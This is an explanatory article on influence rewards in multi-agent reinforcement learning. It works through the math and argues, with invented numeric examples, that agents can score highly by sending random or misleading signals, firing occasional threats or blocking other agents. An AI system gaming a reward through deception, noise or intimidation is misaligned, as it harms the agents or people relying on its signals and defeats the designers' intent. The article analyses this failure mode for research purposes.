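# Gaming influence rewards through erratic or noise-driven behavior

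## How influence rewards work

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions it learns to favor the actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together in the same environment, and each agent's actions affect the others. An influence reward is a bonus that a designer gives an agent for changing what other agents do. The bonus depends on how much the others' behavior changes, not on whether the change helps anyone, so an agent may be able to earn it through erratic behavior or meaningless signals.

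### Why designers pay for influence

An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent can observe and outputs one probability per action. Training adjusts the network to raise the agent's total future reward, with each reward multiplied by a fixed discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its original value. *Task reward* is the reward the environment gives for doing the task. When a designer adds an influence reward, the agent that receives it is the *influencer*, and the agent whose behavior changes in response to a message or physical action is the *listener*.

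Groups of agents often learn poorly from task reward alone. One reason is that each agent learns while the others are also changing their policies, so what worked earlier in training may stop working. Another is that rewards arrive rarely or late. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a predator–prey game in which one predator steps aside for a teammate. This brings the first predator no closer to the prey and earns no immediate reward, but some steps later the teammate reaches a better position for the capture. When the team's reward comes, it does not show which earlier action made the capture possible.

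Learning to communicate poses a similar difficulty. A designer can give the agents a channel for sending symbols to one another, but the symbols carry no penalty for sending and have no meaning at the start of training (game theorists call this cheap talk). A sender gains nothing from informative symbols until a listener responds to them, and a listener gains nothing from responding until the symbols are informative. By the end of 2018, several teams had reported that self-interested agents do not learn to use such a channel effectively.

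One remedy is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the designer adds to the task reward to encourage useful behavior before the task itself gives any reward. The best-known kind is the curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, argued that curiosity is often not enough for a team because it ignores how agents interact, and situations where one agent affects another often lead to parts of the environment that no agent would reach alone. Earlier social bonuses did account for other agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalized an agent when its reward differed from those of the rest of the group, but this requires each agent to see the others' rewards.

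The founding work on influence rewards, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), proposed rewarding an agent for its causal effect on other agents' actions, which it can observe. This was meant to avoid the need for access to the other agents' rewards, which the agent cannot observe in many settings. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. The bonus uses three quantities from information theory.

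### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) gives the formula H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its logarithm, adds up the results and changes the sign. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. All figures from here on are in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325, because guessing heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

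Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another distribution Q over the same outcomes, using the formula D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln (p(x)/q(x)). For example, if P is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q can change the result, and in this example it gives 0.511.

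Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives two equivalent forms of it. The first is a difference of entropies, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The second is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

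Suppose a weather forecast predicts rain on half of all days, and a walker takes an umbrella on 90% of the days with a rain forecast and 10% of the others. Without the forecast, the walker's choice is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip, with an entropy of 0.693. With the forecast, it is as predictable as a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, with an entropy of 0.325. The mutual information between the forecast and the choice is the difference, 0.368. It would be zero if the walker ignored the forecast and 0.693 if the walker always followed it. The maximum here is 0.693 because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the choice.

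### The influence reward step by step

At a given moment, a listener, j, observes its own part of the environment, sⱼ, and the action, aₖ, of an influencer, k. The listener's policy gives the probability of each of its possible actions, aⱼ, given both observations, written p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ). The influence reward compares these probabilities with the ones the policy would have given if the influencer had acted differently.

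To make the comparison, the algorithm replaces the influencer's real action with the alternatives that were open to it and reads off the listener's probabilities in each case. Everything else stays as it was, including what the listener observes and what its network has retained from earlier steps. That makes the comparison counterfactual in the strict sense: it concerns what would have happened in this particular situation, with only one thing changed. The algorithm then averages the resulting policies, giving each action ãₖ the weight p(ãₖ | sⱼ), the probability that the influencer would have chosen it:

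p(aⱼ | sⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | ãₖ, sⱼ) p(ãₖ | sⱼ), with the sum running over the influencer's possible actions ãₖ.

The result is the listener's *marginal policy*, its behavior when the influencer's action is left out of account. The influence reward is the KL divergence from the marginal policy to the policy that the listener actually followed after seeing aₖ. With several listeners, the influencer receives the sum:

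cₖ = Σ D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ), with the sum running over every listener j.

In an invented example, an influencer advances with probability 0.25 and waits with probability 0.75. The listener turns left 80% of the time when the influencer advances and 40% of the time when it waits, and otherwise turns right. The listener's marginal probability of turning left is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The KL formula then gives the rewards.

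| Influencer's action | How often | Listener turns left | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.193 |
| Wait | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Average over both | | 0.50 | 0.063 |

Advancing earns almost ten times as much influence reward as waiting because it moves the listener further from its average behavior. A second listener that behaved the same way whatever the influencer did would add nothing to either reward, because its policy given the influencer's action would equal its average policy, making the divergence between them zero.

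The average in the bottom row is also the mutual information between the two agents' actions. The entropy of the listener's turn is 0.693, and its average entropy once the influencer's action is known is 0.630, which leaves the same 0.063. The equality holds in general. In the definition of mutual information, the ratio of the joint probability p(aⱼ, aₖ) to the product p(aⱼ) p(aₖ) simplifies to p(aⱼ | aₖ)/p(aⱼ). What remains is the KL divergence for each of the influencer's actions, weighted by how often the influencer takes that action:

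In situation z, the mutual information between the influencer's action aₖ and the other agent's action aⱼ is I(Aⱼ; Aₖ | z) = Σ p(aₖ | z) D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) ‖ p(aⱼ | z) ), where D is the KL divergence and the sum runs over the influencer's actions.

The expected value of the influence reward is therefore the mutual information between the influencer's action and the listener's action in the given situation. With several listeners, it is the sum of these terms, one per listener. Jaques and colleagues add that whether a trained policy comes close to maximizing this quantity depends on how learning goes. They reward the influencer with the divergence for the specific action taken, rather than the mutual information, because this makes it easier for the influencer to learn which of its actions had the effect. They also tried other measures in place of KL divergence, including pointwise mutual information,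 ln (p(aⱼ | aₖ)/p(aⱼ)), which scores the single action the listener took. In the invented case, an influencer that advanced would score 0.470 if the listener then turned left and −0.916 if it turned right, and the expected value of these scores is the same 0.193.

The bonus does not replace the task reward. The influencer's total reward at each step is

r = αe + βc,

where e is the task reward, c is the influence reward, and the task weight α and influence weight β are numbers that the designer sets. With α = 1 and β = 2, an influencer that advances and earns no task reward at that step receives 0.385, and one that waits receives 0.040. If the task paid it 1 for advancing, it would receive 1.385. Jaques and colleagues raise the influence weight gradually over the early part of training and do not apply it in full from the start.

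### Three ways to compute it

The first version works through visible actions. The influencers act first, and the listeners see those actions before acting in the same time step, even when the influencer is outside the listener's view of the map. An agent that receives the bonus can influence only agents that do not, because if two agents each waited for the other's action, neither could act. The algorithm takes the listener's action probabilities directly from the listener's own network, so training has to be centralized, with one process that has access to every agent's policy.

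In the second version, agents influence each other through messages. At every step, each agent sends one symbol from a small vocabulary, and all the other agents receive the combined symbols at the next step. The agent's network outputs two separate policies. One chooses actions in the environment and trains on task reward alone, while the other chooses symbols and trains on αe + βc. The counterfactual calculation is the same as before, except that alternative symbols replace alternative actions. It measures how much the listener's next action depends on the symbol the influencer sent one step earlier.

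The third version removes the central process. Each agent instead trains an additional network on the behavior it has observed, to predict every other agent's next action from their previous actions and its own view of the environment. The agent runs its alternative actions through this model and computes its own influence reward from the predicted responses. Because an action affects other agents one step later, every agent can be influencer and listener at once. Since a poor model would give a noisy estimate of influence, Jaques and colleagues give the reward only when the listener is within the influencer's field of view, where predictions are more accurate.

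### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested all three versions in two games that Hughes and colleagues describe in detail, and much of the evidence on influence rewards comes from these games. Five agents move around a two-dimensional grid, and each sees only a square window around itself. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. It can also fire a fining beam. If the beam hits another agent, the agent that fired it loses 1 and the agent it hit loses 50. Both games are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better in the short run by acting selfishly but the group does worse if everyone does so.

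In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field that depends on a river elsewhere on the map. As waste builds up in the river, apples appear more slowly, and above a certain level they stop appearing. Each episode starts just above that level, so no agent can earn anything until one goes to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam. An agent cannot pick apples while it cleans, so each agent does best by staying in the field if others do the cleaning.

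In *Harvest*, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The probability of regrowth at each step is 0.05 when three or more apples lie within two squares, 0.02 when there are two, 0.005 when there is one and zero when there are none. On average, a spot with three neighboring apples refills in 20 steps and a spot with one neighbor in 200, and a patch that agents have stripped bare never recovers. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The group earns most if its members spread out and leave some apples on every patch, but another agent can take any apple that one leaves.

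### Later kinds of influence reward

Some later methods reward an agent for affecting what happens to another agent, rather than which action that agent chooses. Wang and colleagues proposed two such rewards. The first is the mutual information between one agent's state and action and the other agent's next state. The second measures how much one agent's behavior changes the other's expected reward, so it reflects the value of the interaction as well as its size.

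The original reward covers the influenced agent's action in the same step or the next one, and SCIC, a 2024 method, likewise estimates one agent's causal effect over a single step. MAGIC, a method by Yu and colleagues, measures influence over a longer period. It holds the situation and the other agents' current actions fixed, replaces only the influencer's action, and uses a learned model of the environment to simulate several steps ahead. The influence score grows with the distance between the teammates' simulated futures, and a separate factor reduces the bonus when the team's result is poor. Other methods also tie influence to the task. PMIC, an earlier one, encourages mutual information on stretches of play that earned high returns and discourages it on those that earned low ones.

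Other methods apply the counterfactual comparison to something other than a listener. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts how much an agent's action changes the parts of the environment that respond directly to actions, then subtracts the average change expected under the agent's current policy. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) rewards each agent for its own contribution to the group's joint exploration. Influence rewards are now one of several options for teams with sparse task rewards. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) groups them with other bonuses based on mutual information, then turns to a bonus for long-range novelty.

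The influence reward's closest relative is *empowerment*, an idea from 2005. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information that an agent can achieve between its own actions and the future state it will observe, and Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) applies empowerment to groups. Each agent maximizes control over its own future and treats the effects of other agents' actions as interference. In an altruistic variant, an agent chooses the actions that most increase another agent's control over that agent's future.

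## The case that noise can score higher than useful signals

Trained systems sometimes meet an objective as written without doing what it was meant to achieve. One program that had to sort a list returned an empty list, which counts as sorted, and another deleted the file that held the target output. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends the idea to settings with several agents. Each agent optimizes an imperfect proxy for its goal, and one agent's optimization can damage another even if neither intends harm.

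The influence reward is a metric of this kind. In *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL* (2018), an earlier draft of their paper, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues reward actions that produce "relatively higher change in the other agent". They hoped that this would encourage cooperation, but the formula measures only the size of the change. The argument that an influencer can exploit this starts from a limit on how large the reward can be.

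### Predictable influencers earn nothing

The marginal policy, with which the influence reward compares the listener's actual policy, averages over the influencer's possible actions, including the real one, a. If the influencer takes it with probability π(a), the marginal probability of any response is at least π(a) times the probability of that response after a. The ratio between the two policies therefore never exceeds 1/π(a). The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of that ratio, so

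influence reward for action a ≤ −ln π(a).

An action the influencer takes half the time can earn at most 0.693 from each listener, and one it takes one time in a hundred can earn at most 4.605. An action it always takes earns nothing, because −ln 1 is zero. In the earlier example, where the influencer advances a quarter of the time, the limit for advancing is 1.386 and the actual reward was 0.193.

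Averaging the limit over all of the influencer's actions gives the entropy of its action:

expected influence reward ≤ H(Aₖ | z),

where z is whatever the calculation treats as known, normally the listener's view. Mutual information leads to the same bound, since the entropy that remains once the listener's response is known cannot be negative. The entropy of the listener's own action sets a second limit, so a high score requires variation on both sides. With several listeners, the bound applies to each one separately. An influencer with four listeners can earn up to four times its own entropy.

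A fully predictable agent therefore earns no influence reward, however much the others depend on it. If one agent in *Cleanup* cleaned the river at every step, the other four would depend on it for every apple they ate, but its influence reward would be zero because averaging over its possible actions would change nothing.

The influence reward reaches its limit when the listener copies the influencer. After action a, the listener does a with probability 1. Its marginal probability of doing a is π(a), because that is how often the influencer does it. The KL divergence is then 1 × ln(1/π(a)), or −ln π(a), and its average is the full entropy of the influencer's behavior. A listener that always did the opposite, or had any other distinct response to each action, would produce the same numbers.

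In reinforcement learning, a reward of −ln π(a) is called an *entropy bonus*. Many training algorithms include a small one so that an agent keeps trying different actions instead of settling on one too early. Jaques and colleagues gave their communicating agents such a bonus. In the best settings for *Cleanup*, its weight for the choice of symbols was 0.000789, and the influence weight was 2.752. If a listener copied every symbol, the influence reward would act as a second entropy bonus more than a hundred times as strong as the intended one, even after allowing for the factor of 0.0758 by which they scaled down the communication part of the training objective. No real listener copies so faithfully, but the comparison suggests how strong the pressure toward unpredictability could become.

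The pressure also changes actions that affect the task. When the listener copies and only the current step matters, the influencer maximizes its total reward by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(αe/β), where e is the task reward for that action. With equal weights and two actions whose task rewards differ by 1, the best policy takes the worse action 27% of the time, whereas without the influence reward it would never take it.

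### The apple example

Influence can also carry useful information. Jaques and colleagues describe a moment in *Cleanup* when an influencer could see the whole apple patch and a listener at the river could not. The influencer turned left, away from the patch. The listener could infer that no apples had appeared, because the influencer would otherwise have gone right.

A simplified example with invented numbers compares such a signal with noise. An apple is present one time in ten, and only the influencer sees whether it is there. The influencer sends a red or a blue signal, and the listener then goes to the apple patch or stays where it is. The listener earns 1 for going when there is an apple or staying when there is none, and 0 otherwise. With no signal, its best choice is always to stay, which earns 0.9 on average.

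Suppose the listener follows the signals, going on red and staying on blue. It is then copying the influencer in the sense just described, so the influencer's reward for each signal is −ln of the probability that it sends that signal.

An honest influencer sends red when there is an apple and blue when there is none. The listener is always right and earns 1. Red is rare and earns the influencer 2.303, while blue is common and earns 0.105, for an average of 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325. A second influencer ignores the apple and flips a coin to choose the signal. Each signal now earns the influencer 0.693, but the listener is right half the time and earns 0.5.

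| Influencer's signals | Share of red | Listener's average reward | Expected influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blue | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Honest | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.325 |
| Red at random, one time in ten | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.325 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The coin flip earns the influencer more than twice as much as honesty does, and it leaves the listener worse off than silence would. This fits Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure, in which an agent that could do well hurts its own results because of another agent's actions.

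Honest signals score lower here because they can vary only as much as the fact they report. An apple that appears one time in ten is fairly predictable, so reports about it are too. A choice between two signals is least predictable when a coin flip decides it, and that scores 0.693. If apples appeared half the time, honest signals would also score 0.693, and the influencer would gain nothing by switching to noise. Noise therefore has an advantage only when one outcome is more likely than the other, which is common. Warnings, for example, are mostly useful when the danger is rare.

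The two middle rows of the table have the same influence reward, both in total and for each signal. Red means that there is an apple in one row but means nothing in the other, where following it earns the listener 0.82, less than the 0.9 it would earn by ignoring the signal. The rewards match because the formula depends only on how often the influencer sends each signal and how the listener responds to each, not on whether an apple is there. To a listener that cannot see the apple patch, private information and noise both look like unpredictable variation, and the formula rewards both at the same rate.

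An influencer could benefit from moving only slightly from honest signals toward coin flips. If it sent one false red signal in every hundred rounds, its expected influence reward would rise from 0.325 to 0.347, while the listener's average reward would fall by 0.01. More false alarms would keep raising the influence reward until half of all signals were red. This matters because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by small adjustments, and each one toward that point would be rewarded.

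Changing the measure of influence does not remove the problem. Jaques and colleagues found that their results held up across several alternative measures. One was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each of two distributions from their midpoint. Under this measure the coin flip scores 0.216 and honest signals score 0.085, a slightly larger ratio than under KL. Another alternative, pointwise mutual information, has the same average as the KL version and gives the same ranking.

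All of these scores are for a listener that keeps following the signals, but a listener that learns from its own task reward would have reason to stop following signals chosen by a coin flip.

### Whose view sets the alternatives

The scores so far weight each alternative signal by its probability from the listener's point of view. The listener cannot see the apple, so it expects an honest influencer to signal red one time in ten. Using the probabilities from the influencer's point of view instead would completely change the result for honest signals.

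An honest influencer that sees an apple sends red with probability 1, so blue gets a weight of zero given what the influencer sees. The average over alternatives then equals the listener's actual response to red, and the influence reward is zero. The reward is also zero in every round without an apple. The coin-flipping influencer still scores 0.693, because seeing the apple patch does not help to predict the coin.

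The entropy of the influencer's action splits into two parts that make the difference precise:

H(Aₖ | sⱼ) = I(Aₖ ; Sₖ | sⱼ) + H(Aₖ | Sₖ, sⱼ).

The left side is how unpredictable the influencer is to the listener. The first term on the right is the part of that unpredictability that comes from what the influencer sees and the listener does not. The second is the randomness that remains once the influencer's view is known. Both terms can earn reward if the weights come from the listener's view, but only the second can if they come from the influencer's view.

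| Influencer's signals | Listener's average reward | Score with the listener's view | Score with the influencer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Honest, but wrong 5% of the time | 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.199 |
| Always blue | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Red at random, one time in ten | 0.82 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Red for every apple, and in 4 of 9 rounds without one | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.618 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

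With the influencer's view, constant signals and honest signals both score zero. Among signals that score above zero, those that help the listener least score highest. In the row with 5% errors, the influencer receives a reward of −ln 0.95, or 0.051, for a correct signal and −ln 0.05, or 2.996, for a mistake. The reward for a mistake is 58 times as large, so training would push the influencer to make more mistakes.

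Jaques and colleagues use different versions in different parts of their work. The main formula weights the alternatives by p(ãₖ | sⱼ), the listener's view. The earlier draft does the same and also conditions on the memory in the listener's network. Their discussion of causal inference repeats this for the version with visible actions, where the calculation holds the listener's view and internal state fixed. Under this definition, an honest signal earns 0.325.

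The supplement is less definite. Its final text conditions on "all relevant u and s background variables", where u is a network's memory and s is an agent's view. Read literally, that could include the influencer's view, though an older copy named only the listener's view.

The third version of the reward, in which each agent predicts the others with its own model, does take the influencer's point of view, because the model has access only to what the influencer observes. The formulas for this version do not specify the weights on the alternative actions. The weights consistent with the rest of the calculation are the influencer's own action probabilities given what it observes, and with those weights an influencer that reports honestly and without error earns no reward.

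There is also a practical reason to expect this in other implementations. The influencer's network outputs the probability of each action given what the influencer sees, but no network in the design outputs those probabilities given what the listener sees. To get them, a programmer would have to average the influencer's policy over everything the influencer might be seeing at that moment, which takes an additional model or many samples. Using the influencer's own probabilities is much easier. *The Challenge of Multi-Agent Coordination*, a journal-club summary of the work, describes the alternatives as samples from the influencer's own policy. This secondary account does not settle what the original experiments did, but it shows that some readers understand the method this way.

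The released code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), includes the two games and an option to train agents with the model of other agents, but its documentation does not specify the weights.

A designer could avoid the choice by giving every alternative signal equal weight, however often the influencer sends it. In the apple example, every influencer in the table, including the one that always sends blue, would then score 0.693 with a listener that follows signals. Noise would no longer score higher than honest signals, but only because both would score the same. The reward would measure only how strongly the listener would react to a different signal, and an influencer could earn it by making the listener dependent on signals that never change.

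### Three routes to a high score

An influencer scores well when its behavior is hard to predict and the listener's behavior depends on it. It can meet both conditions without helping anyone, through random behavior that others must track, physical disruption or misleading signals. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge in describing their first experiment that influence may be "non-cooperative".

Random behavior can earn influence reward when other agents have to track it. For example, two agents might repeatedly have to pass through a pair of doorways, where they collide if they choose the same one. The influencer moves first and the listener sees the move. If the influencer always takes the left door, the listener always takes the right one, and the influence reward is zero. If the influencer picks a door at random, the listener has to take the other door each time, and the influencer earns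 0.693 per crossing. The random choice doesn't improve the task outcome, and the listener now has to wait for the influencer to move instead of planning its route in advance.

In the apple example, the listener loses nothing by ignoring a meaningless message, but in the doorway it risks a collision if it ignores the other agent's random movement. Responding to that movement is its best option, so its own learning will not lead it to stop responding.

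An influencer can also change what a listener does physically, by blocking its path, colliding with it or threatening it. In both games, agents can threaten each other with a fining beam. In an invented example, an influencer fires near a listener on one step in ten. The listener backs away 95% of the time after a shot and 5% of the time otherwise, so it backs away on 14% of steps overall. Firing earns an influence reward of 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.14) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.86) = 1.677, and holding fire earns 0.043. With the influence weight of 2.521 that Jaques and colleagues found best for *Harvest* in the model-based version, a shot brings a bonus of about 4.2. If task reward counts in full, that bonus exceeds the reward of 1 that the influencer loses by firing.

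An influencer that fired at every step would be fully predictable, so under the entropy bound it would earn no influence reward, however frightened the listener was. The reward therefore favors occasional threats over constant ones.

Jaques and colleagues checked their influence reward with an experiment that shows how large the reward for physical control can be, although the control in their case was benign. One agent is shut in a box. The other can open the box with a special action or go straight to an unlimited supply of apples. Without the influence reward, the free agent never opened the box once training had settled. With it, the agent opened the box in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and the influence reward jumped when the box opened. They describe the effect as "in this case, prosocial", and the qualification matters because the formula has no term for whether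 the listener gains or loses. If the special action closed the box on a free agent and shifted the listener's action probabilities by the same amount, the reward would jump by the same amount. This follows from the formula, but the experiment did not test it.

The versions of the reward differ in how much disruption they detect. The version with visible actions compares the listener's choices within a single step, so it detects a listener swerving when it sees the influencer coming, but not a collision that stops the listener from completing a move it had already chosen. The model-based version looks one step ahead and has to predict how the environment will change in between, so a blocked path or a fine can affect the score by changing the listener's situation.

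Jaques and colleagues note that rewarding only influence on visible listeners, as the model-based version does, could encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also seek company. It could just as well reward an agent for crowding another. They mention that when Guckelsberger and others earlier tried to build a video-game adversary that maximized its control over the player's next state, the resulting agents tended to stay near the player.

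**Misleading signals.** In the apple example, an influencer could send red when there is no apple and blue when there is one. It would send blue one time in ten and earn the same 0.325 as an honest influencer. A listener that still went on red and stayed on blue would be wrong every time and earn 0. If the listener learned the reversed code, it would earn 1 again, because the reversed signals carry as much information as honest ones. False alarms are harder to correct for. The influencer that sends red for every apple and also in four of every nine rounds without one earns the maximum of 0.693. Its red signals carry some information, because an apple is more likely after red than after blue, but only one red signal in five is sent when there is an apple.

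Manheim lists input spoofing among the ways one agent can cause another to fail, and gives an example of manipulation from electricity markets. Some grids set prices and output with an optimization program whose criteria are known. An owner of power plants or lines can time maintenance so that the program sets prices in the owner's favor, as Enron did. The manipulator must be able to predict how the other system will respond. Misleading signals work in the same way, because the listener has a settled habit of going when it sees red, which it may have learned when red was reliable.

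### Comparison with the "noisy TV" problem

Curiosity bonuses have a similar weakness. A common type rewards an agent for the error of a model that predicts what the agent will observe next. Usually the error shrinks as the model learns, and the agent moves on to unfamiliar places. But if the environment contains a screen that shows random images, the model can never learn to predict the next image, so the error stays high and the agent can keep collecting the bonus by standing in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

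In both cases the bonus rewards unpredictability, whether or not there is anything to learn from it. A curious agent has to find a source of randomness in its environment and wastes its own time watching it, while an influencer can produce the randomness itself, and the listener does worse as a result. A television shows random images whether or not anyone watches, but a noisy message earns influence reward only as long as the listener lets it affect its actions.

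## The case that listeners will ignore useless signals

Jaques and colleagues use this dependence to defend the influence reward. They accept that physical influence may be non-cooperative, but argue that a communication channel does not have this problem. A listener can ignore a message that contains nothing valuable. Because its action policy learns from task reward alone, it will change its planned action only if the message helps it earn more of that reward. They therefore hypothesize that influential messages must give the listener useful information.

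Decision theory supports much of this. Let u(a, x) be the listener's task reward for taking action a in situation x, which it cannot fully see. Without a message, the best it can do is

V₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, x)].

If it receives a message m before acting, it can choose the best action for each message, and its expected reward becomes

V = Σ p(m) maxₐ E[u(a, x) | m], with the sum running over the possible messages.

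V is never lower than V₀, because the listener can always take the same action after every message. If it strictly prefers a different action after some message, V is higher than V₀. So if a listener always chooses its best action and never has to break a tie, any influence on it comes with a gain. In the apple example, V₀ is 0.9 and honest signals raise V to 1.

The result holds only if the listener knows how often each message goes with each situation and the messages do not change the rewards themselves. Even then, it only compares a signal with silence, and it puts no lower limit on the gain, so a signal can have a large influence while the gain is close to zero.

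### Cheap talk

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches concepts from game theory and reinforcement learning, distinguishes cheap talk from signalling and Bayesian persuasion. Cheap talk is free and commits the sender to nothing. Signalling is credible because it is costly, and in Bayesian persuasion the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. Jaques and colleagues' agents use cheap talk, so its theory is the natural starting point.

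The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the fact lies in. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplies a correct one.

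For example, suppose the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants its action to match the number, and the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.1 to each of them. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to misreport. If the sender wanted the action to be at least 0.25 higher, the only equilibrium would be *babbling*, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is always an equilibrium, even when the two sides want the same thing.

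An influencer that earns only influence reward gains from any change in the listener's behavior. Suppose it has been honest in the apple example, the listener follows its signals, and there is no apple this round. Sending blue would earn 0.105 and sending red 2.303, so the influencer earns more by sending red whether or not there is an apple. A listener that anticipated this would stop believing red, and the same reasoning rules out every partly honest scheme that the listener would still follow. With a single round and no task reward for the influencer, babbling is the only equilibrium. The listener still earns 0.9 but loses the 0.1 that honest signals would have added.

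Jaques and colleagues rely on repetition to avoid this outcome. Their agents interact many times, and a speaker that sends unreliable information "would lose influence with the listener over time". *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) gives some theoretical support for learning under repetition. It replaces the rational sender in Sobel and Crawford's model with a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the reward from sending each message for each fact. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and always responds with its best action.

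When the two sides want the same thing, babbling does not last. If one message becomes slightly more common for one fact, the receiver's response to it moves toward that fact, the sender earns more, and the algorithm sends the message more often. In 1,000 simulated runs with 21 possible facts, all starting from babbling, the final policies achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of the gain from full disclosure. When the sender wants higher actions than the receiver does, the learning never settles, as the sender keeps exaggerating and the receiver keeps adjusting. Even so, both sides do better in the simulations than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

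This supports the argument that listeners are free to ignore useless signals, with two reservations. The receiver in Calvano's model responds immediately to each change in the sender's policy, which no agent in *Cleanup* or *Harvest* can do. Calvano's sender also has a stake in which action the receiver takes, and it moves away from babbling because pointing in the right direction earns it a higher payoff. An influencer with no task reward has no such incentive in its own reward.

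### The communication experiment

Jaques and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewarding agents for influencing others through messages. They compared these agents with others that had the same channel and network but learned their communication policy from task reward alone. The agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned a higher collective reward for most of training in both games. By the end, their collective reward was 166 in *Cleanup* and 951 in *Harvest*, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary agents without a channel.

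The most favorable result for the defense is that the best setting for *Cleanup* had a task weight α of 0, so the communication policy received no task reward. In the best setting for *Harvest*, α was 1. An influencer with α = 0 gains nothing directly from helping anyone, so if its messages were useful, a plausible reason is that listeners were selective. Another possible reason is that the part of the network that chooses symbols shares its lower layers with the part that chooses actions, and those layers also learn from task reward.

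*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows that this sharing can make an agent's messages match its actions even when the messages carry no information to the other agent. Pairs of agents played simple games with new payoffs every round, each sending a symbol and then picking an action. The symbols matched the senders' later actions, which looked like communication. But the match was about as strong when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it (0.198, against 0.202 with real messages, in games with two actions per player). It was almost as strong when they did not train the part of the network that produced the symbols (0.171), and it almost vanished when symbols and actions came from separate networks (0.028). The shared layers sort situations by the action the agent is about to take,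 so even untrained symbol outputs tend to reflect that action.

Jaques and colleagues use a similar measure, *speaker consistency*, which scores how regularly a symbol goes with an action. Agents with the influence reward scored higher than the comparison agents. Both groups had the same network design, so sharing cannot explain the difference. But consistency describes only the sender. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), points out that a receiver could be ignoring messages however informative they are.

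The games of Lowe and colleagues provide evidence that agents ignore messages they have no use for. Changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89.3% of games with two actions per player and 99.9% of games with eight. Further tests suggested that this was because both agents could see the payoffs, which let each predict the other's action about as well without the message as with it.

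Jaques and colleagues looked for the same selectiveness in their own agents. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, which they take to mean that listeners respond only when it is worthwhile. When influence was above average, the symbol one agent sent and another's next action had high mutual information, but over all time steps there was little sign of coordination.

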